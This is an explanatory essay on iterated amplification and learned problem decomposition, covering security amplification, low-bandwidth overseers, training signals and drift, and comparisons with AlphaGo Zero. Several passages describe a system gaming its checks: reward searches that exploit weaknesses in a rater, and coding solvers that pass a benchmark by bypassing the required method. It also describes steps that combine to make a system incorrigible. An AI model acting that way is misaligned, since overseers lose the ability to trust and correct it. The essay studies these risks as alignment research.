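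Dividing up the words does not protect against a misleading argument, because someone still has to judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano hoped that agents could judge this more abstractly, by deciding how to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises before opening any of them. He could not rule out that some wrong arguments would stay convincing however abstractly the agents examined them. But he struggled to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that people would be wrong to accept an argument that passed such a test.

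He also sketched a mathematical version. Imagine a procedure that generates queries at random, and let µ(Q) be the probability that it produces query Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so rarer queries count as more complex. Half the time, the procedure generates some other query, then picks one of the N subqueries that arise in answering it. If Q′ is a subquery of several larger queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

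µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

Q′ is therefore simpler than any of those larger queries that contributes at most 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. If each query has 16 subqueries, that fraction is 1/32, so a subquery has to leave out about five bits of information about the query it came from. "When did this event happen?" is the right sort of subquery, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the effects of the Spanish flu, or many other topics.

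Suppose that splitting always produces simpler queries until they reach some basic level of complexity, and that every attack on a single person is more complex than that level. A group that splits its queries is then harder to attack than one person, and a group made of such groups is harder still. Christiano said his definition of complexity could not be the right one and hoped someone would find a better one.

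### Overseers who see very little

The argument works only if the basic queries are simple enough that none of them is an attack. To estimate how simple, Christiano imagined people searching for attacks on a thoughtful AI researcher who knows about the danger. One person trying a query every 30 seconds would try about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would try two million. Even slightly selective searchers might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random trials would. He concluded that it would be practical to test whether 100 million random queries contain an attack, and he would have been surprised if they did. He felt "pretty safe" with 10⁸ possible inputs and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, but did not know at what point between them attacks would begin to appear.

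William Saunders, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on projects for iterated amplification with Evans and Stuhlmüller, called an overseer with such a restriction "low-bandwidth". He converted Christiano's two figures into more familiar amounts of information:

| What the overseer sees | About 10⁸ possible inputs | About 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
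| Words in any order from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |

The figures for typical English are probably too high, because they imply only about 2.6 bits of information per word. Even at one bit per letter, a common estimate, the range would be closer to 6 to 22 words.

The limit applies to the original question and to the result of every subquery. A low-bandwidth overseer passes everything else along without looking at it. A "high-bandwidth" overseer takes requests in ordinary language and has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much as they can. Ought's experiments used high-bandwidth overseers. Saunders pointed out that if high-bandwidth oversight fails, low-bandwidth oversight will fail too. Success would be weaker evidence about low-bandwidth oversight, because each 15-minute task would still have to be divided into far smaller ones.

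With so few possible inputs, someone could record the overseer's response to each one. A lookup table of these responses could then replace the person, provided that the overseer's choice depends only on the current input. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that copies of a lookup table could perform some task, no matter how many are used, should have the same doubt about a low-bandwidth overseer. At Christiano's pace, filling in a table of 10⁸ entries would take about 500 person-years, and filling in one of 10³⁰ entries would be impossible.

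The table would be a fixed decomposition after all, though a very fine-grained one. People could check every entry before training began, but the trees built from those entries would still vary from question to question.

However, checking entries separately would not show that they work well together. Christiano's example involves "corrigible" behaviour, which roughly means that a system is honest, follows instructions and lets people correct it. Suppose a group of agents has to decide how to help a user. One agent asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks what action would best serve those values. Both questions look harmless, but together they make the system pursue an approximate model of the user's values, whatever the user says. This weakens Stuhlmüller's argument for supervising each step, because steps that people would endorse one at a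 time can still lead to a bad result. Christiano said that being sensible would not be enough, and that the people involved would need to understand what makes a system incorrigible.

The small inputs also exclude much of what people know. Someone who sees a whole task draws on knowledge they could never write down, and a low-bandwidth overseer cannot use it. Saunders therefore rejected the common description of iterated amplification as an AI learning to reason from people. In the low-bandwidth version, people would first work out explicit methods of reasoning, and the AI would learn those methods. People would need to know beforehand how to split tasks into tiny pieces without losing usefulness or corrigibility, what corrigibility is, and how to approach difficult philosophical questions. A high-bandwidth overseer could use good judgement to settle some of this during the task. Saunders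 said that understanding the difference had made him more nervous about whether the approach would work.

Christiano's account of how such a group might recognise a picture illustrates the difference. He had played a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows, justifying each claim with simpler ones. One debater might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and then support the claim about the ears by saying that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If they still disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, he believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could classify images by following the same steps in reverse. But people do not recognise cats this way, so they would have to invent the method.

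It is an open problem whether a small set of simple questions could support unlimited reasoning. Christiano called such a set a "core" for reasoning and thought that research in the style of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI alignment, might find one. If amplification works well, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand, and about a 50% chance that it would use "a messy core learned from humans". People could check every step of an explicit core in advance, but a messy core would bring back the unexplained human habits that the restriction was supposed to remove.

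### Translating one sentence

Translation is Wei Dai's standard example of a skill that people cannot divide. A fluent speaker can translate a sentence when they see all of it but cannot fully explain how, so they cannot divide the skill into pieces for others. Christiano proposed splitting such tasks anyway and accepting worse results at first. After enough rounds, he wrote, the agent might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. The group would then have to recover the ability using outside sources, including human translators.

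In an online exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai asked how such a group could match the best machine translators. He could see only one way, which was for each person to act as a "human transistor", simulating the translator's neural network and ignoring everything they knew about language. Christiano expected a simpler method to work. The group would turn the source text into a representation of its meaning, then express that meaning in the target language, with richer representations in later rounds.

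Wei Dai asked him to work through one subtly ambiguous sentence. It began "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and continued "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's procedure tries every way of cutting the list of words into two phrases. For each cut, it asks:

1. What are the most plausible meanings of the first phrase, and how plausible is each?
2. What are the most plausible meanings of the second phrase, and how plausible is each?
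3. For every pair of these meanings, what could the two phrases mean together, and how plausible is the combination?

One cut comes just before "couldn't". A possible meaning of the first phrase is "a noun phrase that refers to y and whose use implies x". The second might mean "a verb phrase which says that its subject satisfies w and whose use implies z". The combined meaning is that whatever y refers to satisfies w, with both x and z implied. Since x, y, z and w are pointers, the agent that joins the phrases needs to know how nouns and verbs combine, but not that the sentence is about children. To compare this meaning with its rivals, an agent asks what would follow if it were true, whether the speaker would have had another way to say it, and how likely anyone is to want to say it.

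This procedure gave Christiano one reading. He took Wei Dai's other reading to be that the undisciplined children tended not to be able to sit still. He wasn't sure the group could find that second reading without searching a very large database for similar usage, or deliberately testing meanings close to the first. He had not worked out the whole tree, which he said would be exponentially slow. A 20-word sentence can first be cut in 19 places, and there are about 1.8 billion ways to keep cutting until only single words remain. But the sentence contains only 210 phrases, counting every unbroken run of words. If training taught X to give a phrase's meanings in one call, most of the work would disappear, as it does for powers of a permutation.

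Christiano's example shows that a person can contribute something useful from a very small input, but not that the translations would be good. His confidence came mostly from a game in which someone names a task that seems hard to split and he suggests a way to split it. He reported that it seemed very hard to get stuck. Wei Dai remained doubtful, partly because linguistic analysis might be harder for a model to learn than translation.

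Wei Dai was more concerned about corrigibility than about translation. Helping someone takes a sense of what they mean and when to ask, which is no easier to spell out than a translator's skill. He expected overseers who see only fragments to take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. They could consult outside people about how to be helpful, but a long question might corrupt the person answering it, and with short questions the overseers would miss much of what that person knows. Christiano called this "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

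### Finding the fault in a tree

Wei Dai also asked how the system would learn from its mistakes. Suppose a customer returns a batch of bad translations. A neural network learns from such errors by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights a little. In iterated amplification, H is fixed and the bad translation comes from an enormous tree of small steps, so it isn't obvious which steps should change.

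Saunders suggested that a parent agent could run the same query several times, using different approaches or random choices, and that the system could keep a store of background knowledge and revise it after feedback. Wei Dai replied that repetition doesn't help when everyone who acts as H makes the same mistake, for example if the whole field of linguistics had a concept wrong. He also didn't see how feedback would lead the system to the right correction. Saunders agreed about repetition, but thought people could design trees in which errors can be traced. The system would start from a wrong word, find the agent that produced it, check which of that agent's inputs was wrong, and continue down the tree.

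Wei Dai's counterexample was the translation of an ambiguous sentence into a language that forces a choice between its two meanings. One large subtree estimates how likely the first meaning is, and another does the same for the second. If the system picks the wrong meaning, the fault could be almost anywhere in either subtree. Because each agent sees only a few words, nobody can judge whether an intermediate result in the tree makes sense. A programmer debugging ordinary translation software can make that judgement, and the Elicit developers worked in much the same way, with the whole paper and the correct answer in front of them.

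Saunders then proposed a closer analogue of backpropagation:

1. Start at the top of the tree, where feedback has supplied the correct answer.
2. For each subquery, ask how its answer could change to make the answer above it more correct.
3. Treat the changed answers as targets, and repeat the process for the subqueries below.

He thought this might even improve on ordinary backpropagation, which is based only on the effects of very small changes. An overseer who understood a step's purpose could choose larger changes sensibly.

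Wei Dai raised several difficulties. The fault might be in how an agent combined its subanswers rather than in the subanswers. Following every branch might take exponential time. When a step handles symbols instead of continuous quantities, many different changes to its inputs could give the correct output, with nothing to indicate which change is right.

Saunders answered that the backward pass visits each node once and does a fixed amount of work there, so it takes about as much computation as running the tree forwards, though it might need several passes. In backpropagation, too, several inputs can contribute to an error, and the algorithm adjusts them all. With symbols, an overseer might have to try combinations of changes, which could take exponential time, but understanding the step might let it rule out enough of them to keep the search manageable. To make faults within an agent's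 own step correctable, designers could store the method for every operation as data that agents look up, so that a correction could change the method.

The estimate of the work required is reasonable for a complete tree. After distillation, however, a single call to X replaces most of the tree, so the backward pass has no nodes to visit there. Storing the methods as data has a different drawback, because the ways of splitting questions would then change whenever feedback indicated that this would improve the results. That is a form of learned decomposition, although people could read what was learned.

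Saunders illustrated readable learning with a system that does not know that vases can break. One of its agents looks up "vase" in a database, finds nothing, and carries on until the vase breaks. After this feedback, the system adds a sentence to the database saying that vases are breakable. Next time, the same lookup finds the sentence and the system is more careful. A person could read the new entry and delete it if it were wrong. But each agent understands only a small part of the original decision, and Saunders said that he and Wei Dai were still trying to work out whether the agents together could identify the missing sentence in a reasonable time.

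Christiano did not expect to repair trees in this way. When something went wrong, he would add it to a database of experiences, or use amplification to update a short summary of them, and trust the process that uses this record to make decisions. He wanted the system to make fewer errors than one trained by reinforcement learning, rather than make the same errors and then correct them. Wei Dai asked what would happen if H lacked a useful concept, such as implicature (what a speaker conveys without stating it). The system would then have to invent linguistics. If its defenders assumed it could do science in general, no example of a hard task could count against it.

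Christiano replied that a reinforcement learning agent finds some way to perform the task without doing science, and that iterated amplification should use the same mechanism. Wei Dai pointed out that such an agent finds its mechanism by searching for whatever works, and that Christiano had earlier written, "Searching for trees that do well empirically is scary business". Christiano accepted that some trial and error is unavoidable. For example, someone predicting the output of a random circuit of 20 logic gates hidden in a box can, at some point, only guess and check. He wanted to be careful with such searches and keep them to a minimum. Some methods found this way may work without any structure that people can detect, and these would need their own safety argument. His reply therefore allows some learning from results, though he did not settle how much.

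### What became of the proposal

From the start, Christiano said that his largest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all, and that people could test this by playing the part of the agents. He had experimented with it in a programming project called dwimmer, which made him more optimistic about his claims for security but left him ambivalent about whether the method was a practical way to automate programming in the short term. In a note he later added to his proposal for security amplification, he still called the basic approach plausible but said that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work".

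Years later, a reader asked why people rarely discussed meta-execution or security amplification any more. They had found only one passing reference to either in the previous three years, and wondered whether researchers had stopped thinking the problem important, had run out of ideas, or were too few to cover every approach. The only person who replied compared these approaches to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and said the bureaucracy itself wouldn't necessarily behave well. This was a doubt about safety, whereas Wentworth had doubted that such a bureaucracy would be competent. Christiano had listed the same safety problem as an open question when he first argued for small inputs. Some language models now choose their own recursive calls as they work, but they read far larger inputs than any he considered safe.

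## The case for letting the model learn to decompose

In meta-execution, agents choose subquestions using the judgement they already have. The case for learned decomposition starts from the idea that training can improve this judgement, because choosing a subquestion is itself a task. Its input is a question and what the system has found out so far, and its output is the next subquestion. If amplification can train a system to compare transit designs, it should also be able to train that system to choose what to ask about them.

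Christiano and colleagues say in a parenthesis of the 2018 paper that H might hand over even tasks like "identify a useful subquestion" once X is very sophisticated. They also expected X to eventually help weigh the answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) also describes training systems to find good subquestions and combine the answers. Evans and colleagues treat answering questions, splitting them and combining the answers as the same kind of problem, turning one string of text into another, so a single model can learn all three.

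### Why people's own splits may not be enough

Evans and colleagues doubted that the way people usually solve problems would yield the most useful decompositions. People split problems to suit their own memory and knowledge, but the best split for iterated amplification depends on what X can answer in one call, which changes from round to round. If X can compute sixth powers of a permutation but not cycle lengths, halving the exponent is the better choice, though it might not be a few rounds later. A learned decomposition can adapt to these changes without anyone having to notice them.

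A person's questions also limit what knowledge the system can contribute. Suppose H compares two transit designs and never thinks to ask about flooding. X may learn a great deal about floods, but none of it will reach the answer. H could avoid this by asking X "What have I missed?", but H would then be letting X help choose the questions. Stuhlmüller and Byun accepted this kind of delegation when they called decomposition another subtask.

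Ought found that people struggle to invent good decompositions. *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a new judge had to decide which expert's answer to each question was honest, in the same way. Ought expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but they did not. Many of the strategies worked only for this game or for music reviews, and Ought's own staff found the problem hard too. In one extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the original question.

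This is a reason to look beyond the splits people think of first. But it also means a model trained to imitate those participants would have had little worth copying, so how the model learns matters a great deal.

Let d(q | Q, T) be the probability that the system asks subquestion q next, given the original question Q and the list T of subquestions and answers so far. One choice of q is to stop asking and answer Q. The halving rule is a fixed d. For σ¹³(a) and an empty T, it gives probability 1 to σ⁶(a). Training can change the probabilities in a learned d.

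### Imitating the person's subquestions

The simplest way to train d is to raise the probability of the choices that H made:

maximise E[log d(q | Q, T)], averaged over the decisions in H's transcripts

The score is highest when d asks each subquestion as often as H would in the same situation. H′ in the 2018 design learns this way, so its subquestions match H's except for imitation error. The objective doesn't reward asking better questions than H's, so if H overlooks flooding, H′ learns to overlook it too.

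Researchers can check for drift by collecting fresh transcripts and measuring the probability d assigns to H's choices. The gap between the average log probability and the best possible one (which depends on how much H's own choices vary) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. However, a small gap can hide rare mistakes. Suppose H′ asks something H would never ask one time in a hundred, and otherwise matches H exactly. The gap is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, which looks negligible, but a tree of a thousand decisions would contain about ten such subquestions.

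Imitation also gives no guidance on which mistakes matter. Ought made this point when explaining why it switched from asking participants to produce answers by decomposition to asking them to judge answers. A model that can't copy a demonstration exactly needs some measure of which departures from it are worse. For example, replacing "cost" with "price" in a subquestion is usually harmless, but leaving out "per year" may ruin the answer. The imitation objective penalises each change according to how rarely H makes it, regardless of the damage it does.

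### Asking the amplified system what to ask

Another approach is to put the choice to H and the copies of X together. For a given Q and T, they answer the question "Which subquestion would help most next?", and d learns to predict their reply, q*:

maximise E[log d(q* | Q, T)], where q* is the reply of Amplifyᴴ(X)

H might ask one copy of X for ten possible subquestions, ask other copies what each would reveal and whether X could answer it reliably, and then choose. This lets H recognise a good question without having thought of it. Ought's participants had a human version of this method, which Christiano and Saunders suggested. The judge always began by asking the experts how to choose between the two answers, and then followed their method. Ought thought that this strategy and the others it listed could be developed into better ones, but that none seemed sufficient on its own.

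As long as H makes the final choice, human judgement still governs the decomposition. HCH allows a person to take advice, so a subquestion that H chooses after consulting X need not count as drift. But making every choice would take too much of H's time, so H′ would have to take over, and d would then learn from a team that relies on an earlier version of d. If the team starts to favour a kind of question for a bad reason, the next d will produce more questions of that kind and the next team will rely on them more. The questions could become very different from the ones H would choose, even though each version was approved by the one before.

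Instead of naming the best subquestion, the team can rate the ones that d proposes. If r(q, Q, T) is the team's rating of how much q would help, the objective becomes

maximise E[r(q, Q, T)], averaged over the subquestions that d proposes

In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019) argued that when an iterated amplification system answers any question, it is in effect choosing the answer its overseer approves of most. He concluded that the system could learn to decompose problems better than the people who first demonstrated how. But he also warned that a series of updates could make it behave very differently from those people, and that designers might need to limit how far its behavior could move from theirs.

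Wei Dai objected that a long enough search would find answers that get high ratings by exploiting a weakness in the rater. If one proposal in a million fools the rater, a search through a thousand proposals will probably miss it, while a search through ten million will find about ten. Saunders agreed, and thought imitation had the same problem, since the people or teams a system imitates may also search for the highest-rated answer. He hoped the rater could use more computation as the number of proposals grew, or reject many good proposals to avoid accepting a bad one. He said both ideas still needed to be worked out.

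### Rewarding good final answers

The third way to train d uses only how the whole attempt turned out. If S(Q, A) is a score for the final answer A, the objective is

maximise E[S(Q, A)], averaged over the answers reached by asking d's subquestions

REINFORCE, a common method, makes every subquestion in a transcript more probable in proportion to the final score. A useless subquestion in a successful transcript therefore gets the same credit as the one that solved the problem. Over many transcripts, useless subquestions become neither more nor less probable on average. If the wording drifts away from what a person would have written and the score doesn't change, REINFORCE doesn't correct the drift.

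This method can discover subquestions that neither people nor the current system would have recommended, because it tries them and keeps what works. If halving the exponent gives the right answer 85% of the time and asking about cycles gives it 90% of the time, training will favour the cycle question. But human judgement enters only through S, so if some string of symbols that no person can interpret makes X answer correctly 91% of the time, training will favour the string over both.

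Most of the tasks that iterated amplification is meant for have no S. The amplified system could be asked to score the answers, but if it uses d to do so, the scores can miss the same problems as the answers. Suppose that d stops including questions about maintenance when it compares transit designs. A design that is cheap to build but ruinously expensive to maintain will look excellent and get a high score, because the evaluation leaves out maintenance too. To catch the omission, the evaluation has to include some questions that d cannot change, such as a checklist that people wrote. A fixed decomposition may therefore still be necessary for judging answers, even when the system has learned its own way of producing them.

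Designers can also penalise departures from H's questions. If d₀ is a model trained by imitation, the objective becomes

maximise E[S(Q, A)] − β · KL(d ‖ d₀)

where a larger β holds d closer to d₀. For a single choice of subquestion, the best d is proportional to d₀(q) · exp(s(q)/β), where s(q) is the expected score after asking q. This penalty makes drift harder but does not rule it out. Suppose that d₀ asks a strange subquestion once in 100,000 times, that this subquestion always leads to a score of 1, and that every alternative leads to 0. With β = 1, the subquestion remains very rare. With β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the system asks it about 18% of the time.

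William_S was most optimistic about mixing imitation with reward. Imitation starts from human knowledge, which avoids much exploration, and it may lead to less surprising behaviour. Training on reward can improve on imitation where the human demonstrations were poor or where a model can't reproduce them exactly.

### New subquestions need trained answers

However d learns, a new kind of subquestion helps only if X has learned to answer it by training on questions from the distribution D. For example, until D includes questions about cycle lengths, a d that learns from reward will get a low reward whenever it asks for a cycle length. It will then become less likely to ask again, even though the question could be very useful once X had been trained to answer it.

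Adding "How long is the cycle containing a?" to D is not enough, because amplification also needs a way to answer it. One way is to ask how many steps lead from x back to a. Amplification can look up σ(x) and answer 1 if it is a, or otherwise one more than the number of steps from σ(x) back to a. D must also include these intermediate questions. With this rule, X has to learn the distances one at a time, up to 64, whereas the halving rule reaches the 63rd power in five levels. The new question may still be worthwhile, but finding out requires doing the training first.

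A designer could automate this by adding to D any new subquestions that d produces. However, as Christiano and colleagues point out, D also determines how X divides its limited capacity among questions. If D follows d, X will be trained more on the new subquestions and less on the ones people ask. After enough rounds, a person who split questions the old way again might get worse answers from X than before, which would make the change difficult to undo. Keeping a share of human subquestions in D would prevent some of this, but it would use some of X's capacity for subquestions that d no longer needs.

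### How small changes add up

A simple calculation shows how drift could build up. Suppose that, in each round of training, 3% of the decompositions that still resemble people's change into ones that people would not recognise, and that none ever changes back. After 20 rounds, the share that has changed is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

or about 46%. It passes half after 23 rounds and approaches 100% if training continues.

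The 3% is an illustration, since nobody has measured such a rate. The calculation assumes a constant rate, but drift might slow down as the system settles on good questions or speed up as X loses practice at the old ones. The most important assumption is that changes are permanent, which makes sense when each round learns only from the previous one, as when H′ has replaced H in choosing subquestions for d to copy. Random errors might partly cancel out, since X became more reliable than its overseer in *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, but a consistent bias, such as one caused by rewarding strange but effective questions, would not.

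Fresh human transcripts change the result because each round then has H's own choices to learn from. Let fₜ be the share of decompositions that has changed after t rounds, and suppose that fresh transcripts restore a fraction r of the changed ones at the end of each round:

fₜ₊₁ = (1 − r) · (fₜ + 0.03 · (1 − fₜ))

| Share restored each round | Changed after 20 rounds | Changed in the long run |
|---|---|---|
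| None | 46% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 21% |
| 20% | 11% | 11% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |

Even a modest amount of correction limits drift. If the transcripts correct every decomposition that has drifted, at most 3% are wrong at any time, and only until the end of the round. The 2018 design works roughly this way, because H keeps supplying transcripts throughout training and H′ keeps learning from them. An H′ that imitates H with a 3% error rate still has a 3% error rate in the twentieth round. Drift reaches 46% only if each H′ imitates the previous H′ instead of H.

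The transcripts have to cover the kinds of question on which d has changed, since transcripts about bus routes will not correct a strange way of splitting questions about tunnels. People also have to make them with the current X, because which question makes sense next depends on the answers X now gives. Pulling d back to H's choices removes its improvements along with its mistakes, including subquestions that H would have welcomed if shown them. To keep those subquestions, a designer has to ask people to review new subquestions as well as write their own, which works only while people can judge the new ones.

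### The projects proposed in 2019

The 2018 experiments used hand-written decompositions and a separate model for each task, so they did not show whether one model could learn to decompose many kinds of problem. Evans and colleagues outlined three projects that would help answer this question.

The first applies iterated amplification to high-school mathematics. Its example is to find the derivative of f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ at x = 1, where g(y) = y − 2. One way to split the problem is to write f as the polynomial 3x³ + x² − 2x, differentiate it to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and substitute 1 to get 9. The suggested dataset is an existing collection of computer-generated problems in algebra, probability, number theory and other topics. The best ordinary model had answered 76% of these correctly when the quantities were within the range seen in training, and 50% when they were outside it. Splitting the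 problems might help most with quantities outside that range.

The decompositions could come from people, or from running the problem-generating program in reverse. Evans and colleagues also proposed a control in which a model trains on the same decompositions but only writes out the steps along with the answer. If this model did as well as the amplified system, the benefit would come from the extra information in the training data, and answering the pieces in separate calls would add little.

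The second project takes its decompositions from computer programs. A program for sorting a list calls smaller procedures, which call others, and a model can learn to imitate each call as well as the final output. Earlier research had trained models to do this for sorting and addition, and one team let procedures call themselves, which gave perfect results on problems larger than those in training. Evans and colleagues wanted to distill such computations into a single call, or to reproduce the earlier results in a system that could also learn from human decompositions in ordinary language. They expected distillation to be difficult and to produce larger errors on inputs unlike the training data.

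The third project is about when to decompose. For each question, the system first gives a fast answer with one call to the model. It then decides whether to use up to n more calls to produce a slower answer by decomposition, balancing accuracy against a stated penalty for the extra calls. It could learn this decision by running both methods during training, or it could use the slow method whenever its confidence in the fast answer was low. Stopping is one of the choices open to d, so the system would learn that choice as well.

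All three projects would mainly test imitation. They could show whether a model can learn to decompose and which decompositions help, but little would cause a model to drift when it learns from human or programmed examples. Testing for drift would require adding amplified judgement or reward and comparing the subquestions from one round to the next.

There seems to be no published account of anyone completing any of the three projects. Evans and colleagues were not working on them in June 2019. Their forum post *Machine Learning Projects on IDA* (2019) summarised the document, and a reader asked for a follow-up if anyone took the projects on, but none appears there. Ought was still offering the projects to interested researchers in October 2019.

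The closest work was at Ought, where Saunders led a group that trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, on examples of decomposition. One system split questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last, looked up each part on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Another learned to split estimation problems. For example, to estimate the number of cells in a tiny species of frog, it should divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. GPT-2 could learn only from examples in a strict format, and even then its steps matched the human ones just 15% of the time.

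Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising. The decompositions may have been good despite the low match rate, since the same quantity can often be estimated in several ways. But the low rate shows that the error allowed by "up to imitation error" can be large when the examples come from people instead of a short program. GPT-2 is also very weak by current standards. In the first system, Google answered the subquestions, so no X was learning from the combined answers, and the experiment tested learned decomposition without the rest of iterated amplification.

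The group also measured how much data a model needs to learn small decomposition tasks, including mathematical word problems. As in other areas of machine learning, each time the error halved, the amount of data needed grew by a constant factor, which depended on the task. If the factor were 10, reducing the error to a quarter would take 100 times as many examples. Ought used early estimates like these to choose the format for its estimation problems, because some formats needed far less data than others. It later turned to evaluating arguments, forecasting and Elicit, where human developers wrote nearly all of each decomposition.

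## Does learned decomposition answer the bitter lesson?

Sutton does not discuss iterated amplification, but his essay suggests an objection to it:

1. In the long run, general methods that use more computation overtake methods that build in how people think.
2. Iterated amplification builds in how people split problems.
3. Therefore some more general method will overtake iterated amplification.

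The evidence for the first step is historical. When a chess program used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, researchers who had tried to program human understanding of chess complained that people did not play that way. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton calls the mistake "building in how we think we think". The phrase fits a written decomposition, since people who write down how to split a question are describing how they believe they would solve it. He accepts that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, and because built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

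Researchers now make the same complaint about programs that direct language models. *SimpleEvol* (2026) concerns systems in which a language model writes and improves rules of thumb for solving a problem. It argues that an elaborate human-designed framework around the model does not reliably improve the results, and that a better model may lead more directly to better solutions when the framework is simpler.

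The second step needs a qualification. X can solve problems holistically, so iterated amplification does not force it to think as people do, but H's decomposition still determines the answers X learns to give. If H's way of splitting a question leads to a poor answer, more computation will only make X better at reproducing that answer.

Supporters of learned decomposition can reply that training improves the splits too. Sutton allows researchers to build in "meta-methods" that discover structure, and he wants the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us". If researchers fix only the procedure of splitting a question, answering the pieces and combining the answers, and training chooses the pieces, the scheme seems to qualify as a meta-method. More computation would then mean more candidate subquestions and better choices among them. On this view, the bitter lesson counts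 against the hand-written halving rule but not against a model that can learn to ask about cycles.

### What teaches the model to split questions

Whether this reply works depends on the training signal for d, the model's choice of subquestions. If d learns by imitating H, it can at best match H's choices, so more computation helps only until it does.

If d learns from people's approval, it can ask questions they would not have proposed, but only ones they would accept. Their way of thinking still limits d because they judge the questions, even though they no longer write them. If the chess researchers of the 1990s had trained a program by rating how sensible its moves looked, instead of writing their understanding of chess into it, they might well have given low ratings to the moves that won.

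An outside measure of success removes that limit, so d can improve in ways nobody would have approved in advance. This answers Sutton's objection, but it removes the reason for using iterated amplification because, as Christiano and colleagues concede, a task with an outside measure needs no human decomposition.

An outside measure also doesn't reward a system for continuing to split problems. *DecompGym* (2026) tests whether AI coding agents can design decomposition algorithms for large optimization problems. In Benders decomposition, for example, a master problem settles the decisions that complicate the rest, and subproblems generate constraints that improve the master problem. The benchmark requires an answer within 1% of the best known value, but a solver can achieve that with a heuristic that bypasses the decomposition, so a language model also reads each solver's code to check that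 it uses the required method. Training on the answer alone would reward the heuristic as much as the decomposition.

A designer could try to get around the dilemma by training d on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, and then using it on tasks that a program can't check. Some habits might carry over, such as asking whether a list of cases is complete. But training on mathematics wouldn't teach d how to weigh a cheaper tunnel against years of disruption to the people living above it. The designer would also have no independent way to tell whether the habits had carried over to the new tasks.

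### AlphaGo Zero's fixed search and outside winner

AlphaGo Zero, a version of the Go program AlphaGo, shows that a system can split problems and still satisfy Sutton. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its neural network takes a board position and gives two outputs: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. The program uses them as follows:

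1. It runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions the search has found beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has tried it.
2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move on the way there.
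3. The program chooses its move using π, a set of probabilities that favours the moves the search tried most often.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, recorded as +1 or −1.
5. The network trains to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a penalty on large weights. This moves v towards the actual result and p towards the choices made by the search.

AlphaGo Zero's designers fixed how its search splits a question. The value of a position always depends on the values of the positions that can follow it, and the program always combines those values by averaging. Training changes p and v, and so changes which moves the search examines and how it judges the resulting positions. AlphaGo Zero therefore has a fixed decomposition and learns which parts of it to search. Its success suggests that a fixed decomposition can be compatible with the bitter lesson if it comes from the structure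 of the task rather than from how experts think about it.

The experiment also shows that imitating people can limit performance. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games between human experts. It predicted experts' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. Likewise, an H′ that predicts H's subquestions well could perform worse than a model that learned to choose its own subquestions.

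Paul Christiano compared this system with his own proposal in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which he wrote in October 2017. In both, a slow process improves on a fast model, and the fast model learns to imitate the slow process:

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | The network that gives p and v | X |
| Slow process | Tree search guided by p and v | H or H′ working with copies of X |
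| Way of splitting | Fixed in code | Chosen by H, or learned |
| Outside check | The rules determine who won | None |

Christiano wanted to replace the tree search with a process that would make a system more capable while keeping it aligned, meaning still trying to do what people want. He did not think tree search would do this for real-world goals, but he hoped that letting a well-meaning system "think longer" might. Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began from the fact that people understand how this kind of tree search works. Nobody has a comparable understanding of how H splits questions.

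The main limit on the comparison with AlphaGo Zero is that the rules of Go decide who wins, whatever the system has learned. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that having a winner in each game keeps p grounded in reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this way, and said that this worry was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments. Another reader suggested that amplification has its own grounding, because at some point H answers without help. Steiner accepted that this was true of the training data. But a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides play at random, and a simulated discussion between H and X has nothing equivalent.

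Suppose v were trained only to match the search's averages of v, and no search ever reached the end of a game. A network that gave every position the value zero would then match its training targets perfectly without having learned anything about Go. Training v to predict the winner, which the final score determines, rules this out. In iterated amplification, only H's own answers and the facts H can look up can rule out the same kind of failure.

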